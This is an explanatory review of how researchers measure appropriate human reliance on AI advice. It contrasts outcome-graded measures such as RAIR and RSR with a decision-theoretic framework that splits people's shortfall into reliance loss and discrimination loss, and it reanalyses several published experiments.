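# A decision-theoretic framework for measuring appropriate reliance on AI advice

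## What is wrong with judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right?

In an AI-advised decision, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final choice. For example, a doctor may read a scan alongside a program's suggested diagnosis, or a judge may see a risk score before setting bail. Organisations often prefer this arrangement to full automation because it leaves a person in control. Researchers also hope it will produce complementary performance, meaning that the person with AI advice does better on average than either the person or the AI alone.

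So far, explanations have rarely led to complementary performance. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) lists 29 decision tasks from studies of AI systems that explain their advice. In 21 of them, people with both the advice and the explanation fell short of complementary performance, and in three more they also reached it without the explanation.

A person who accepts every recommendation scores the same as the AI, and a person who ignores every recommendation scores what they would have scored alone. To do better than both, a person has to choose well when to follow the AI and when to overrule it. Researchers call this appropriate reliance. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) proposes measuring it in experiments by comparing people with a rational decision-maker who faces the same choice with the same information. The paper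 offers this as an alternative to existing measures, which it criticizes for mostly judging reliance by whether the AI's advice turned out to be correct.

### What the decision-maker could have known

The complaint rests on a few ideas from decision theory, which an everyday example can illustrate. A driver has a usual route home, and a navigation app recommends a different one. On past evenings when the two differed, the app's route was faster seven times in ten. That figure is her prior belief, which is what she expects before she learns anything specific to this evening. Then she hears on the radio that a football match has just ended beside the app's route, and she lowers its chance of being faster to four in ten. This is her posterior belief, which is the prior revised to account for the news.

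Suppose that picking the faster road saves ten minutes. The minutes saved are the payoff, the score a decision earns once the outcome is known. The expected payoff is the average of the possible payoffs, weighted by their probabilities. It is four minutes for the app's road (0.4 × 10) and six for her own (0.6 × 10), so she should take her own. On about four such evenings in ten, the app's road will be faster and she will lose ten minutes, but it would be odd to call her choice on those evenings an error of judgement.

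### The usual definition and its refinement

Most studies would count a reasonable decision to accept or reject AI advice as an error if it turned out to be wrong. The usual definition of appropriate reliance is accepting correct advice and rejecting incorrect advice. Accepting incorrect advice is over-reliance, and rejecting correct advice is under-reliance. To apply this definition, a researcher needs only the advice, the person's final decision and the correct answer.

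Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* that a correct final answer is no evidence of reliance if the person and the AI agreed from the start, because the person may have ignored the AI. They therefore borrowed a procedure from the psychology of advice, in which the person answers alone, sees the advice, and then may revise. The answer a person gives, or would give, without the AI's advice is called the human recommendation. They excluded the cases in which it matches the AI's recommendation and computed two shares from the rest.

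**Relative AI reliance (RAIR)** = cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice in which the person switches and ends up right ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and correct advice

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases with a right first answer and incorrect advice in which the person stays right ÷ all cases with a right first answer and incorrect advice

Both run from 0 to 1. Schemmer and colleagues tested them by having 200 people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. One group saw only the AI's verdict, while the other also saw highlights on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlights and 38.9% with them, a difference on the edge of statistical significance, while RSR stayed at about 70%. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (53.9% and 56.3%), so a researcher looking only at accuracy would have missed the change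 in RAIR. Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used the same task and measures with 302 people. They interpreted a higher RAIR as less under-reliance and a higher RSR as less over-reliance. Both measures fell significantly under a 30-second limit among people who saw a chatbot's written explanation of the advice.

### Grading the outcome or grading the strategy

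Like the usual definition, RAIR and RSR sort cases by whether the advice was correct. Fok and Weld named this outcome-graded reliance and raised two problems with it. First, it depends on hindsight, so a patient who consults the best doctor in the world and has an unlucky result would have relied inappropriately. Second, identical cases can receive opposite verdicts. If two loan applicants have exactly the same details and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one repays and the other defaults, following the AI counts as appropriate for one and inappropriate for the other, although nobody could have told them apart.

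They proposed strategy-graded reliance instead, which counts reliance as appropriate when the person follows whichever could be expected to do better, their own judgment or the AI's, given what was known at the time. In their extreme example, a person who is right 60% of the time is unsure of the answer and has advice from an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. Following the AI is sensible, even on the rare occasion when it errs.

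Schemmer and colleagues partly saw this difficulty. They separate systematic errors, which follow a pattern that a person might learn to recognise, from random errors, which do not. They agree that if all of the AI's errors are random, the person should always follow the AI when it is more accurate than they are on average, and never when it is less accurate. They set this case aside as too simple and designed their measures for tasks with many systematic errors. But a study rarely establishes which kind of error its AI makes. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time, a person is right 60% of the time, and nothing on the screen indicates when the AI is wrong. The best policy is to accept all of the AI's advice. This gives a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and the RSR of 0 looks like complete over-reliance.

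Strategy grading is also difficult because whether the person or the AI is expected to do better depends on the information available. Fok and Weld point out that a person who knows only past performance will defer to the better party every time, which makes complementary performance impossible. A person who also knows the features of the case can do better. For example, an experienced photographer overrides a camera's automatic exposure in snow, where it tends to fail. The AI's recommendation is also informative, since someone who knows that a system seldom raises false alarms can accept its positive findings and check only the negative ones. Fok and Weld warn that a person who misjudges the two parties' relative accuracy may rely on the one they expect to do better and still lower the team's performance. They do not provide a way to calculate the best strategy for a given experiment.

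### Three faults in the diagnosis

Guo and colleagues share this motivation, but their criticism is mostly about how experimenters diagnose what is going wrong and decide what to try next.

Judging reliance by whether the AI turned out to be right can lead to contradictory diagnoses. In many experiments, people with AI advice do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone. They would have scored higher by simply following the AI, so they look under-reliant. Yet when researchers sort the errors by the usual definition, they often find that most of the loss comes from accepting bad advice, which is over-reliance. Suppose an AI is right in 40 of 50 yes-or-no cases, and a person accepts nine of its ten wrong recommendations and rejects five of its 40 right ones. She makes 14 errors, nine of them by accepting bad advice, and gets 36 cases right, four fewer than the AI alone. The nine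 accepted errors don't explain the gap, because the AI alone would have made them too. She trails the AI because she rejected five good recommendations and only one bad one. A designer who went by the tally of errors would teach her to doubt the AI more, which would put her further behind unless her new doubts fell on cases the AI got wrong.

Outcome grading also fails to separate wrong beliefs about the AI from wrong choices given those beliefs. The driver who takes the app's road on match night may overestimate how often the app is right (a faulty prior), or she may know its record but fail to take the match into account (a faulty posterior). The log would be the same in either case, since she followed the app and it was wrong, but the remedies differ. Guo and colleagues suggest that telling people the AI's measured accuracy could correct the prior. Failure to use the information in the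 case might call for better incentives, a better display, or "cognitive forcing functions", interface steps that make people think before they accept the advice.

In the two hotel-review experiments, participants could get the same low RSR for different reasons. The AI classified about 86% of reviews correctly in testing, but the researchers chose reviews so that half of the advice shown was wrong, and they did not tell participants how accurate the system was. A participant who assumed that the AI was usually right would have been correct about its general performance, but she would have accepted much of the bad advice in this sample and received a low RSR. Another participant might get the same RSR by reading the reviews carelessly.

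Finally, the usual definition counts every error alike. Suppose a person accepts wrong AI advice in two yes-or-no cases. Given the information on the screen, the human recommendation had a 51% chance of being right in the first case and the AI's had 49%. In the second, the chances were 95% and 5%. Both cases count equally as over-reliance, although in expectation the first choice gave up almost nothing and the second gave up nearly everything at stake. Strategy-graded reliance has the same weakness if it only labels each case appropriate or inappropriate. Guo and colleagues go furthest beyond Fok and Weld in addressing this weakness. They define the strategy-graded idea formally, show how to calculate the best level of reliance for a given experiment, and measure departures from it as lost payoff, with separate amounts for following the AI at the wrong rate and for following it in the wrong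 cases.

### What the older measures have going for them

RAIR and RSR are counts, so anyone with an experiment's log can compute them without modeling what a rational person would have done with the same information. Such a model may itself be wrong. The counts also record a morally relevant difference, which Schemmer and colleagues stress, between a person who would have been wrong anyway and one who gave up a correct answer because of an AI's advice. If a physician would have found a cancer but missed it because of bad advice, that should be recorded whether or not trusting the system was reasonable.

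Other outcome-based measures need even less information. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025) use three figures: the AI's accuracy, the share of recommendations that people follow, and the accuracy of the final decisions. For yes-or-no tasks, these are enough to calculate how often people followed or overruled good and bad advice. In their example, an AI is right in seven cases out of ten and a person follows it in seven. Depending on which seven, the person's final accuracy is 100%, 80%, 60% or 40%. The three figures can therefore separate how often people follow the AI from how well they choose when to follow it. This method is practical because it doesn't require people to give their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. Many real decisions don't include that step, and adding it may anchor people to their first answer.

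The objection to judging reliance in hindsight is also weaker when people can check the AI's answer themselves. Fok and Weld describe an AI that says whether a maze has an exit and draws the path. Anyone can trace the path, so accepting one that runs through a wall is a mistake whether we judge by the outcome or by what the person could have known at the time. The two standards lead to different judgments when chance plays a large part in the outcome, as with loan defaults or re-arrest, which are common subjects in this research.

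Measures based on whether the AI turned out to be right can mislead as a guide to how much a person *should* follow it. Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that under-reliance means following the AI less often than it is right, and over-reliance means following it more often. If the AI is right 70% of the time, following 70% of its advice would be neither. But by their own formula, someone who does this without being able to tell good advice from bad can expect to be right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70% for following all of it. These measures seem to work well for describing what happened, but badly for judging whether people relied on the AI sensibly.

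### What researchers use now

Outcome grading remains the norm. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments that measure appropriate reliance, most of them from 2023 to 2025. Ten take what the review calls the traditional view, which is the usual definition. Ten use RAIR and RSR. The remaining two take the "dominance" view, which asks whether the technology's influence on the person was beneficial or detrimental. The three views label the same events differently, as the cases in which the person and the AI start out on opposite sides of the truth show:

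| First answer | AI advice | Final answer | Traditional | RAIR/RSR | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance | Beneficial over-reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance | Detrimental self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance | Beneficial self-reliance |
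| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance | Detrimental over-reliance |

Every label depends on what turned out to be correct, not on what the person could have expected. Raees and Papangelis cite Guo and colleagues only in passing, among their recommendations for future work, partly because they included only experiments with human subjects and excluded purely theoretical work. Still, none of the three views they tally is based on grading the person's strategy.

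Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) follow the same practice in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of used cars were reasonable, with advice from an AI that was right in exactly 75% of cases by design. Some participants saw only the AI's overall recommendation. Others also saw separate verdicts based on the photographs and on the specifications, or written explanations, or both. The main measure, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, is whether the final decision was correct. The share of correct decisions rose from 61.8% with the overall recommendation alone to 66.9% when participants also saw both the separate verdicts and the explanations.

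Mishra and colleagues then broke the figure down and found that people had mostly become more willing to accept advice, right or wrong. Between those two groups, acceptance of correct advice rose from 67.8% to 77.4%, while rejection of incorrect advice fell from 43.8% to 35.4%. Guo and colleagues' contradiction also appears here. The group that saw only the overall recommendation accepted more than half of the bad advice and rejected about a third of the good, which suggests over-reliance. Yet its members would have gained 13 percentage points by accepting everything, which suggests under-reliance. These figures also don't show whether a careful person could have beaten 75% using the photographs, specifications and prices on the screen. Finding out would require an estimate of the best score attainable with the same information.

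## How does the framework define and measure appropriate reliance?

To compare people with a rational decision-maker, a researcher has to work out what the rational decision-maker would choose and earn. Guo and colleagues adapted a method that Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023) developed in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization* for experiments on how well people make decisions from charts.

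### The original method

Wu and colleagues illustrate the method with a weather forecast. A participant decides each evening whether to salt a car park. They lose 100 points for not salting before a frost, 10 for salting when there is no frost, and none otherwise. The expected low is always 5°C, but the forecast's uncertainty varies from night to night, so the chance of frost is 0.62%, 4.78%, 10.56% or 15.87%, each equally often.

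A rational agent who knows only the average chance of frost, just under 8%, never salts and loses 7.96 points a night on average. If a chart also shows her how uncertain the forecast is, she salts on the two riskier kinds of night and loses 5.69. The chart is worth 2.27 points a night to someone who uses it perfectly. A chart that shows only the expected temperature is worth nothing, because that temperature is 5°C every night.

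The agent's score without the chart is the rational baseline, and her score with it is the rational benchmark. Real participants' scores can look better than they are unless they are compared with these two. In an experiment by Fernandes and colleagues (2018), people used displays of predicted bus arrival times to decide when to leave for the stop. With one display, about 80% of decisions earned more than 90% of the best possible payoff. But Wu and colleagues calculated that someone who ignored the display and always left at the same well-chosen time would have earned between 90% and 96% of the best possible payoff, depending on the scoring rule.

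Wu and colleagues also split a participant's shortfall into belief loss and optimization loss. Belief loss is the part that would remain even if someone made the best possible use of the participant's answers. The rest is optimization loss, which comes from taking in the information but using it badly. For example, a participant who salts on all the safer nights and never on the riskier ones scores terribly, but anyone who knew his habit could match the benchmark by doing the opposite. He has evidently taken in the information, so his whole shortfall is optimization loss. Guo and colleagues kept the baseline and the benchmark but divided the shortfall differently, to suit decisions made with advice.

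### Choosing between two recommendations

A decision task has five elements, which *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* (Hullman, Kale and Hartline, 2024) sets out for experiments in general. The state is the unknown fact that the payoff depends on. The signal is the information available when the decision is made. The data-generating model gives the probability of each combination of state and signal, which determines the prior belief and the posterior belief after any signal. The last two elements are the available actions and the scoring rule, which assigns a payoff to each action in each state.

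Guo and colleagues describe an imaginary experiment in which people predict whether defendants will be re-arrested and earn $0.50 for each correct prediction. They derive a second task from this one, in which a rational decision-maker chooses only whose recommendation to follow.

| Element | Original task | Derived task |
|---|---|---|
| State | Whether the defendant is re-arrested | The same, plus the human and AI recommendations |
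| Data-generating model | How profiles, outcomes and recommendations occur together | The same |
| Signal | The profile, the AI's recommendation and any explanation of it | The profile and both recommendations |
| Action | Predict re-arrest or no re-arrest | Follow the human or follow the AI |
| Scoring rule | $0.50 for a correct prediction | $0.50 if the chosen recommendation is correct |

In the derived task, making the human recommendation and making the final decision are separate roles, although one participant may fill both. The rational decision-maker must choose an answer that either the human or the AI recommended. This restriction makes no difference in a yes-or-no case where the two disagree, because one of them must be right. On a multiple-choice question, both may be wrong, and she must then give a wrong answer.

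The May 2024 version of the framework assumes that people make their own prediction about each case before they see the AI's, and that they consult the AI's recommendation before deciding. Guo and colleagues changed the first assumption in a September 2025 revision. The calculations need a human recommendation for every case, but it can come either from the participant who makes the final decision or from other people who answered the same case without the AI.

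The revision also dropped the AI's explanation from the rational decision-maker's signal, because a program computes it from the case and the AI's prediction. Someone who already has both, and knows how they relate to the truth, cannot learn anything more from the explanation. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) proves this using a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell, which implies that processing a signal cannot make it more valuable for any decision. The proof assumes that the decision-maker sees everything the AI saw. Explanations may still help real people, who often fail to extract all the information in a case. Such help would raise the participants' score but leave the benchmark unchanged.

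### The definitions

The reliance level γ is the probability of following the AI when its recommendation differs from the human's. In the formula, *a* is the final decision, yᴬᴵ is the AI's recommendation, yᴴ is the human's, and the vertical bar means "given that".

**Reliance level:** γ = Pr[a = yᴬᴵ | yᴬᴵ ≠ yᴴ]

The appropriate level of reliance is the rational decision-maker's γ. A person with a higher γ over-relies on the AI, and a person with a lower γ under-relies. Over-reliance here describes a rate across many decisions, whereas under the usual definition a single decision can be a case of it.

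When the truth is *y*, S(yᴴ, y) is the score for following the human recommendation and S(yᴬᴵ, y) is the score for following the AI recommendation. The signal is *v*, and E denotes expected value.

**Rational baseline:** R∅ = max{E[S(yᴴ, y)], E[S(yᴬᴵ, y)]}

**Rational benchmark:** R = E[max{E[S(yᴴ, y) | v], E[S(yᴬᴵ, y) | v]}]

**Value of rational complementation:** Δ = R − R∅

For the baseline, the decision-maker averages each source's score over all cases and then picks the better source once, while for the benchmark she picks the better source for each signal and then averages. Δ is what she gains by choosing separately for each signal, which is also the most that a person choosing between the same two recommendations could gain over the better source alone.

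The participants' average payoff is B, and they achieve complementary performance if B is higher than R∅. To divide the gap between B and R, Guo and colleagues add the mis-reliant rational benchmark, Rᵐ(γ). This is the highest expected payoff for a decision-maker who reads every signal perfectly but must follow the AI in exactly a share γ of disagreements. Setting γ to the participants' own reliance level splits the gap into the two losses.

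**Reliance loss:** (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ

**Discrimination loss:** (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ

### A worked example

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases, each worth one point for a correct answer. The information on the screen separates the cases into three groups. The AI has a 90% chance of being right in each of the first 40 cases, 60% in each of the next 40, and 20% in each of the last 20. Whenever the AI is wrong, the human recommendation is right.

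Always following the AI yields 36 + 24 + 4 = 64 correct answers on average, and always following the human yields the other 36, so R∅ is 0.64. The rational decision-maker follows the AI in the first two groups and the human in the third. She can expect 36 + 24 + 16 = 76 correct answers, so R is 0.76 and Δ is 0.12. The appropriate reliance level is 80%.

A participant who follows the AI in 60% of the cases in each group gets 60% of the AI's 64 correct answers and 40% of the human's 36, so B is 0.528. A rational decision-maker who also had to follow the AI 60 times would follow it where its advantage was greatest, in all 40 cases of the first group and 20 of the second. She could expect 36 + 12 + 8 + 16 = 72 correct answers, so Rᵐ is 0.72.

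The participant's reliance loss is (0.76 − 0.72) ÷ 0.12, or 0.33, and his discrimination loss is (0.72 − 0.528) ÷ 0.12, or 1.6. He under-relies on the AI, but more than four-fifths of his shortfall comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses add up to more than 1 because Δ is only the distance from the baseline to the benchmark, and he scored below the baseline. He would have done better by following the AI every time.

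### Why the losses are in payoff

A simpler measure of mis-reliance would be the distance between a person's reliance level and the appropriate one. Guo and colleagues reject it because the same distance can cost a lot or nothing at all. If neither the human nor the AI recommendation carried any information about the truth, every reliance level from 0% to 100% would earn about the same, and a person far from the "right" level would have lost nothing. The 100 cases show a milder version of the problem:

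| Reliance level | Best attainable payoff (Rᵐ) | Reliance loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.36 | 3.33 |
| 40% | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| 60% | 0.72 | 0.33 |
| 70% | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| 80% | 0.76 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 1.00 |

Following the AI ten percentage points too often causes three times as much loss as following it ten points too seldom, because the extra cases are ones in which the AI is usually wrong. The cases missed by following it too seldom are close calls, in which the AI is right 60% of the time.

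The last row also shows that a low discrimination loss does not always mean good discrimination. A person who accepts all of the AI's advice without reading it has a discrimination loss of zero, because they never choose when to follow it and so cannot choose the wrong cases. The framework counts their whole shortfall as reliance loss, so the two losses have to be read together.

These losses also correspond only loosely to the distinction between wrong beliefs and wrong choices that Guo and colleagues wanted experimenters to draw. Hullman and colleagues list four points at which a participant can lose payoff: starting with the wrong prior, misreading the signal, updating incorrectly, and choosing the wrong action given his beliefs. Someone who overestimates the AI by the same amount in every case still ranks the cases correctly, so his mistaken prior produces only reliance loss. But someone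 with accurate beliefs who misunderstood the scoring rule could also follow the AI too often, so experimenters can't tell from reliance loss alone whether a participant's beliefs or choices were wrong.

### How the older measures score the rational decision-maker

The rational decision-maker makes the best possible use of the information in the 100 cases, but she scores high on RAIR and low on RSR. The AI is right and the human wrong in 64 cases on average, and she follows the AI in 60 of them, for a RAIR of 0.94. The human is right and the AI wrong in 36 cases, and she stays with the human in only 16, for an RSR of 0.44. She accepts more than half of the bad advice, which looks like over-reliance.

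The 20 pieces of bad advice that she accepts all come from the first two groups, where nothing on the screen distinguishes bad advice from good. If she followed the human throughout the second group, her RSR would rise to 0.89, but her RAIR would fall to 0.56 and her payoff would fall from 0.76 to 0.68. The average of RSR and RAIR would still rise from 0.69 to 0.73, so a researcher who weighted them equally would prefer the policy with the lower payoff.

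Schemmer and colleagues do not consider a perfect score on both measures realistic, and they call reliance appropriate if it produces complementary performance. The rational decision-maker passes this test, scoring 0.76 against a threshold of 0.64, but so does the worse policy, which scores 0.68. The test doesn't measure how much room for improvement remains.

### Estimating the quantities from an experiment

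In the worked example the probabilities were given, but a researcher has to estimate them. In Guo and colleagues' imaginary re-arrest experiment, 200 people each judge 20 defendants, first alone and then with the AI's advice. This produces 4,000 observations, each with a profile, an outcome, a human recommendation, an AI recommendation and a final decision.

The baseline is the easiest to find. The researcher scores all 4,000 observations as if the decision-maker had always followed the human, then as if she had always followed the AI, and keeps the higher average. B is the average score of the decisions participants actually made. Wu and colleagues generally prefer to estimate B with a statistical model of participants' behavior, because it can account for factors such as the order of the trials.

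The benchmark requires the probability that each source is right given the signal. If the same few signals recur many times, the researcher can count how often each source was right for each signal and pick the more accurate source. But when the signal includes a detailed profile or a block of text, almost every signal occurs only once. Guo and colleagues therefore calculate an upper and a lower estimate.

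The upper estimate treats the frequencies in the raw data as the true probabilities. A signal that occurs only once then appears to predict its outcome with certainty, so the simulated decision-maker always knows which source was right. If each of the 100 cases in the worked example had a different signal, the upper estimate of R would be 1.00 instead of 0.76.

The lower estimate uses k-means, a standard algorithm that groups similar data points into a chosen number of clusters, *k*. The simulated decision-maker sees only which cluster a case belongs to and follows the source that does better in that cluster. A rational decision-maker could also ignore everything except the cluster, so her expected payoff must be at least as high. In the worked example, merging the second and third groups would lower the estimate to 0.68, because the human recommendation is right slightly more often in the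 combined group.

Using too many clusters makes each one very small, which brings back the problem with the raw data. Guo and colleagues choose the number by cross-validation, forming the clusters on one part of the data and testing them on the rest. More clusters raise the estimated payoff but widen the gap between the estimates from the two parts, so the researcher looks for a number that balances a high payoff against a small gap.

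To calculate Rᵐ, the researcher ranks each participant's 20 cases by the AI's expected advantage, which is the expected payoff from following the AI minus the expected payoff from following the human. She then simulates a decision-maker who follows the AI on the highest-ranked cases, up to the participant's own reliance level, and follows the human on the rest. Because this calculation also depends on the estimated probabilities, it too has an upper and a lower version.

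Calculating Rᵐ separately for each person prevents opposite mistakes from cancelling out. Suppose half of the participants in the worked example had a reliance level of 60% and the other half 100%. Their average reliance level would be the appropriate 80%, but their average Rᵐ would be 0.68, giving a reliance loss of 0.67.

The final step is a bootstrap. The researcher repeatedly draws a random sample from the 4,000 observations and recalculates every quantity. The spread of the results indicates how much each estimate could vary by chance.

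The baseline and the benchmark don't depend on what people do with the AI's advice, so a researcher who has the AI's recommendations and a set of human answers can estimate Δ before running the main experiment and change the task if there is little to gain from combining them.

Later papers estimate the rational decision-maker's beliefs in other ways. Guo, Ustun and Hullman also group similar signals, but they choose the grouping that gives the highest payoff on data held back from the estimation, provided that the result is close to that on the original data. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, train a model to predict the state from the signal and use its probabilities as the agent's beliefs. They recommend cross-validating the model and checking its calibration, meaning that events it gives a 70% chance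 should happen about 70% of the time, because the simulated agent uses those probabilities without correcting them.

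## What has the framework shown about human-AI decisions?

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to data from three published experiments. The AI was far more accurate than the participants in an experiment on fake hotel reviews, and about as accurate in one on law-school admission questions. The third, on re-arrest predictions, varied whether people answered before they saw the advice. The main results use the upper estimate of the rational benchmark. An appendix repeats the calculations with clustered cases, and Guo and colleagues report that all their conclusions still hold.

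### When the AI is far better than the people

In *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, Lai and Tan (2018) asked participants to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, the task that Schemmer and colleagues later adopted. The AI, a simple classifier that weighs individual words, judged 87% of the test reviews correctly. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each. Some saw a heatmap that shaded the ten words with the most weight in the AI's calculation.

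| What participants saw besides the review | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 51.1% |
| The AI's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews, one genuine and one fake | 69.7% |
| The verdict and a heatmap | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the AI is about 87% accurate | 74.6% |

Lai and Tan concluded that advice helps a great deal, and that a heatmap helps about as much as stating the AI's accuracy.

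With one point per correct answer, the rational baseline is about 0.87 points per review, earned by always following the AI. Guo and colleagues found that the rational benchmark was only marginally higher. Unaided people were right about half the time. As a rough estimate, if their mistakes were unrelated to the AI's, at least one of the two would be right on about 94% of reviews, so even someone who always knew which to believe would gain only about seven percentage points over the AI alone. Guo and colleagues conclude that the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementary performance.

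The mis-reliant rational benchmark was also below the baseline in every condition analyzed. Participants followed the AI so much less often than they should have that, even if they had chosen perfectly when to follow it, they would have done worse than someone who always did. This corresponds to a reliance loss greater than 1.

The framework also shows a difference between two displays that had looked nearly equivalent. The heatmap and the accuracy statement led to similar reliance losses, but discrimination loss was lower with the accuracy statement. Lai and Tan's own data give this some support, though the pattern is inconsistent. Participants who saw the accuracy statement followed correct advice significantly more often than incorrect advice. The difference was not significant among those who saw the heatmap, but it was significant among those who saw a heatmap with randomly placed shading.

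Guo and colleagues suggest that the accuracy statement helped because it told people how the AI's verdicts relate to the truth. This is doubtful, since a single figure for every review doesn't directly help people tell good advice from bad. Lai and Tan also falsely told some participants that the AI was only 50% accurate, and these participants still did significantly better than those who saw the verdict with no figure. The participants given the false figure don't seem to have used it as a rational decision-maker would.

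### When people and the AI are equally good

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that the AI had usually outperformed both the people and the human-AI teams in earlier studies of explanations, so for *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* they chose cases on which the AI was about as accurate as people. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed one of that study's three tasks, a set of 20 logical-reasoning questions from a preparation book for the law-school admission test, each with four possible answers. The AI got 65% right, and unaided people in a pilot study got 67%.

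About 100 people took part in each condition. Every assisted group saw the AI's answer and its confidence. Some also saw a written argument for the AI's top answer, or one for each of its top two. An "adaptive" version gave the second argument only when the AI's confidence was low. One of the researchers prepared the arguments, because no automatic method produced reasonable ones.

Every assisted group achieved complementary performance. Participants who saw only the AI's answer and confidence score were 20.1% more accurate, in relative terms, than unaided participants. Adding written arguments did not significantly improve accuracy further. An argument for the AI's preferred answer raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, which Bansal and colleagues interpreted as a sign of over-reliance.

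The potential gain was much larger here than in the hotel-review experiment. If people and the AI made mistakes independently, at least one of them would be right on about 88% of the questions, about 21 percentage points more than the better of the two alone. Guo and colleagues found that participants' performance was only a small part of the way from the baseline to the benchmark.

The reanalysis also changes the explanation for why participants fell short. They followed the AI more often than the rational decision-maker would have in every condition, but this lowered their scores very little. The mis-reliant benchmark was close to the rational benchmark, so almost all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. The question format may be part of the reason. With four options, the person and the AI can disagree and both be wrong, and following the AI in such a case raises the reliance level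 without lowering the score.

Designers would therefore achieve little by making people generally more wary of the AI. Guo and colleagues recommend explanations that help people recognize when the AI is likely to be right, instead of ones that only describe how it reached its answer. The adaptive explanations, an earlier attempt at something similar, made people less inclined to agree with the AI when its confidence was low, but final accuracy did not improve significantly. Bansal and colleagues point out that doubting the AI helps only if the person can then find the right answer.

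### Answering before seeing the advice

*The Impact of Algorithmic Risk Assessments on Human Predictions* (Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton, 2021) tested whether people who see an algorithm's estimate before forming their own view stick too closely to it, an effect called anchoring. The 531 participants, recruited online, read short profiles of offenders sentenced in Pennsylvania and predicted whether each would be re-arrested within three years, giving both a probability and a yes-or-no answer. In the main part of the experiment, one group saw the algorithm's estimate with the profile, while the other answered first, then saw the estimate and could revise. The algorithm was right about 66% of the time, and participants did worse on almost every measure, with or without its help.

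Fogliato and colleagues found no anchoring. People who answered before seeing the algorithm's prediction and people who saw it first performed almost equally well, and those who answered first ended up with probabilities closer to the algorithm's.

Guo and colleagues argue that the equal scores are misleading. The rational baseline was slightly higher for the group that saw the estimate immediately, presumably because the groups happened to judge different offenders, so the same score was a worse result for that group. They also found that people who answered before seeing the estimate had a lower reliance loss and a slightly higher discrimination loss. Answering first seems to have brought people's overall reliance closer to the right amount without helping them tell when to rely on the algorithm. Guo and colleagues present this as contradicting the original study, but it fits one of the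 original findings fairly well. If participants generally gave the algorithm too little weight, those whose answers moved closer to it should have a lower reliance loss.

This result is the least secure of the three. In the appendix with clustered cases, Guo and colleagues write that the anchoring condition "can improve the reliance loss over the non-anchoring effect condition", which appears to contradict this result. But they begin that appendix by saying that all its results agree with the main ones, so the sentence may be a slip.

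Participants in the experiment gave both a probability of re-arrest and a yes-or-no prediction, and they often predicted re-arrest for offenders whose risk they had put well below 50%. They predicted it for 59.2% of offenders, while the algorithm predicted it for 29.5% and 42% were actually re-arrested. Guo and colleagues put both kinds of answer on one payoff scale and conclude that people are better at the probability task. Part of this advantage comes from the scoring rule, under which someone who always answers "50%" earns 0.75 points, while someone who tosses a coin for yes or no earns 0.5 on average.

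A comparison within each task is more informative. Participants who had the algorithm's help gave better probabilities than unaided people, but their yes-or-no answers were only about as good. Fogliato and colleagues had noticed that people moved their probabilities substantially towards the algorithm's but rarely changed a yes to a no. They suspect this was because the screen showed only the algorithm's probability, so people had to convert it into a yes-or-no prediction themselves.

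### A similar split by another method

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, also separate how much people follow an AI from how well they choose when to follow it, but without a rational benchmark. They use signal detection theory, a method from psychology that distinguishes a person's general tendency to answer one way from their ability to tell two things apart. They apply it to ten sets of yes-or-no decisions by 1,229 people, including the hotel-review and re-arrest data and two other tasks from Bansal and colleagues' study. They do not calculate the two losses, but they cite Guo and colleagues among the evidence that people do badly with AI advice mainly because they can't tell good advice from bad.

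Participants initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and kept their own correct answer 80% of the time when it was wrong. These two shares are equivalent to RAIR and RSR. Participants thus accepted 34% of the good advice and 20% of the bad, which suggests that they were weak at telling the two apart and strongly preferred their own first answer.

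That preference lowered participants' accuracy. A person who always followed the AI when they disagreed would have been right in about 62% of those cases, while participants were, by the same figures, right in only about 52%. In the law-school experiment, by contrast, people followed the AI slightly too much and lost little by it.

The balance between the two problems varied by task. For hotel reviews, Berger and colleagues calculate that participants could have done much better just by accepting more advice. For book reviews, where people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%, participants were already about as willing to accept advice as they should have been, so only much better discrimination would have made a large difference. Guo and colleagues' results show the same difference between hotel reviews, where the AI was far more accurate than people, and law-school questions, where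 it was not. Explanations did not consistently improve discrimination or willingness to accept advice across the 16 conditions that included them.

Berger and colleagues recommend having a person and the AI answer separately instead of giving the person advice. If they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides the case. In simulations with the recorded answers, this was 4.45 percentage points more accurate on average than giving advice. The second person agreed with the AI in 71% of the disagreements where the AI was right, but also in 53% of those where it was wrong. The improvement therefore came mostly from siding with the AI more often, and little of it came from better distinguishing the AI's right answers from its wrong ones.

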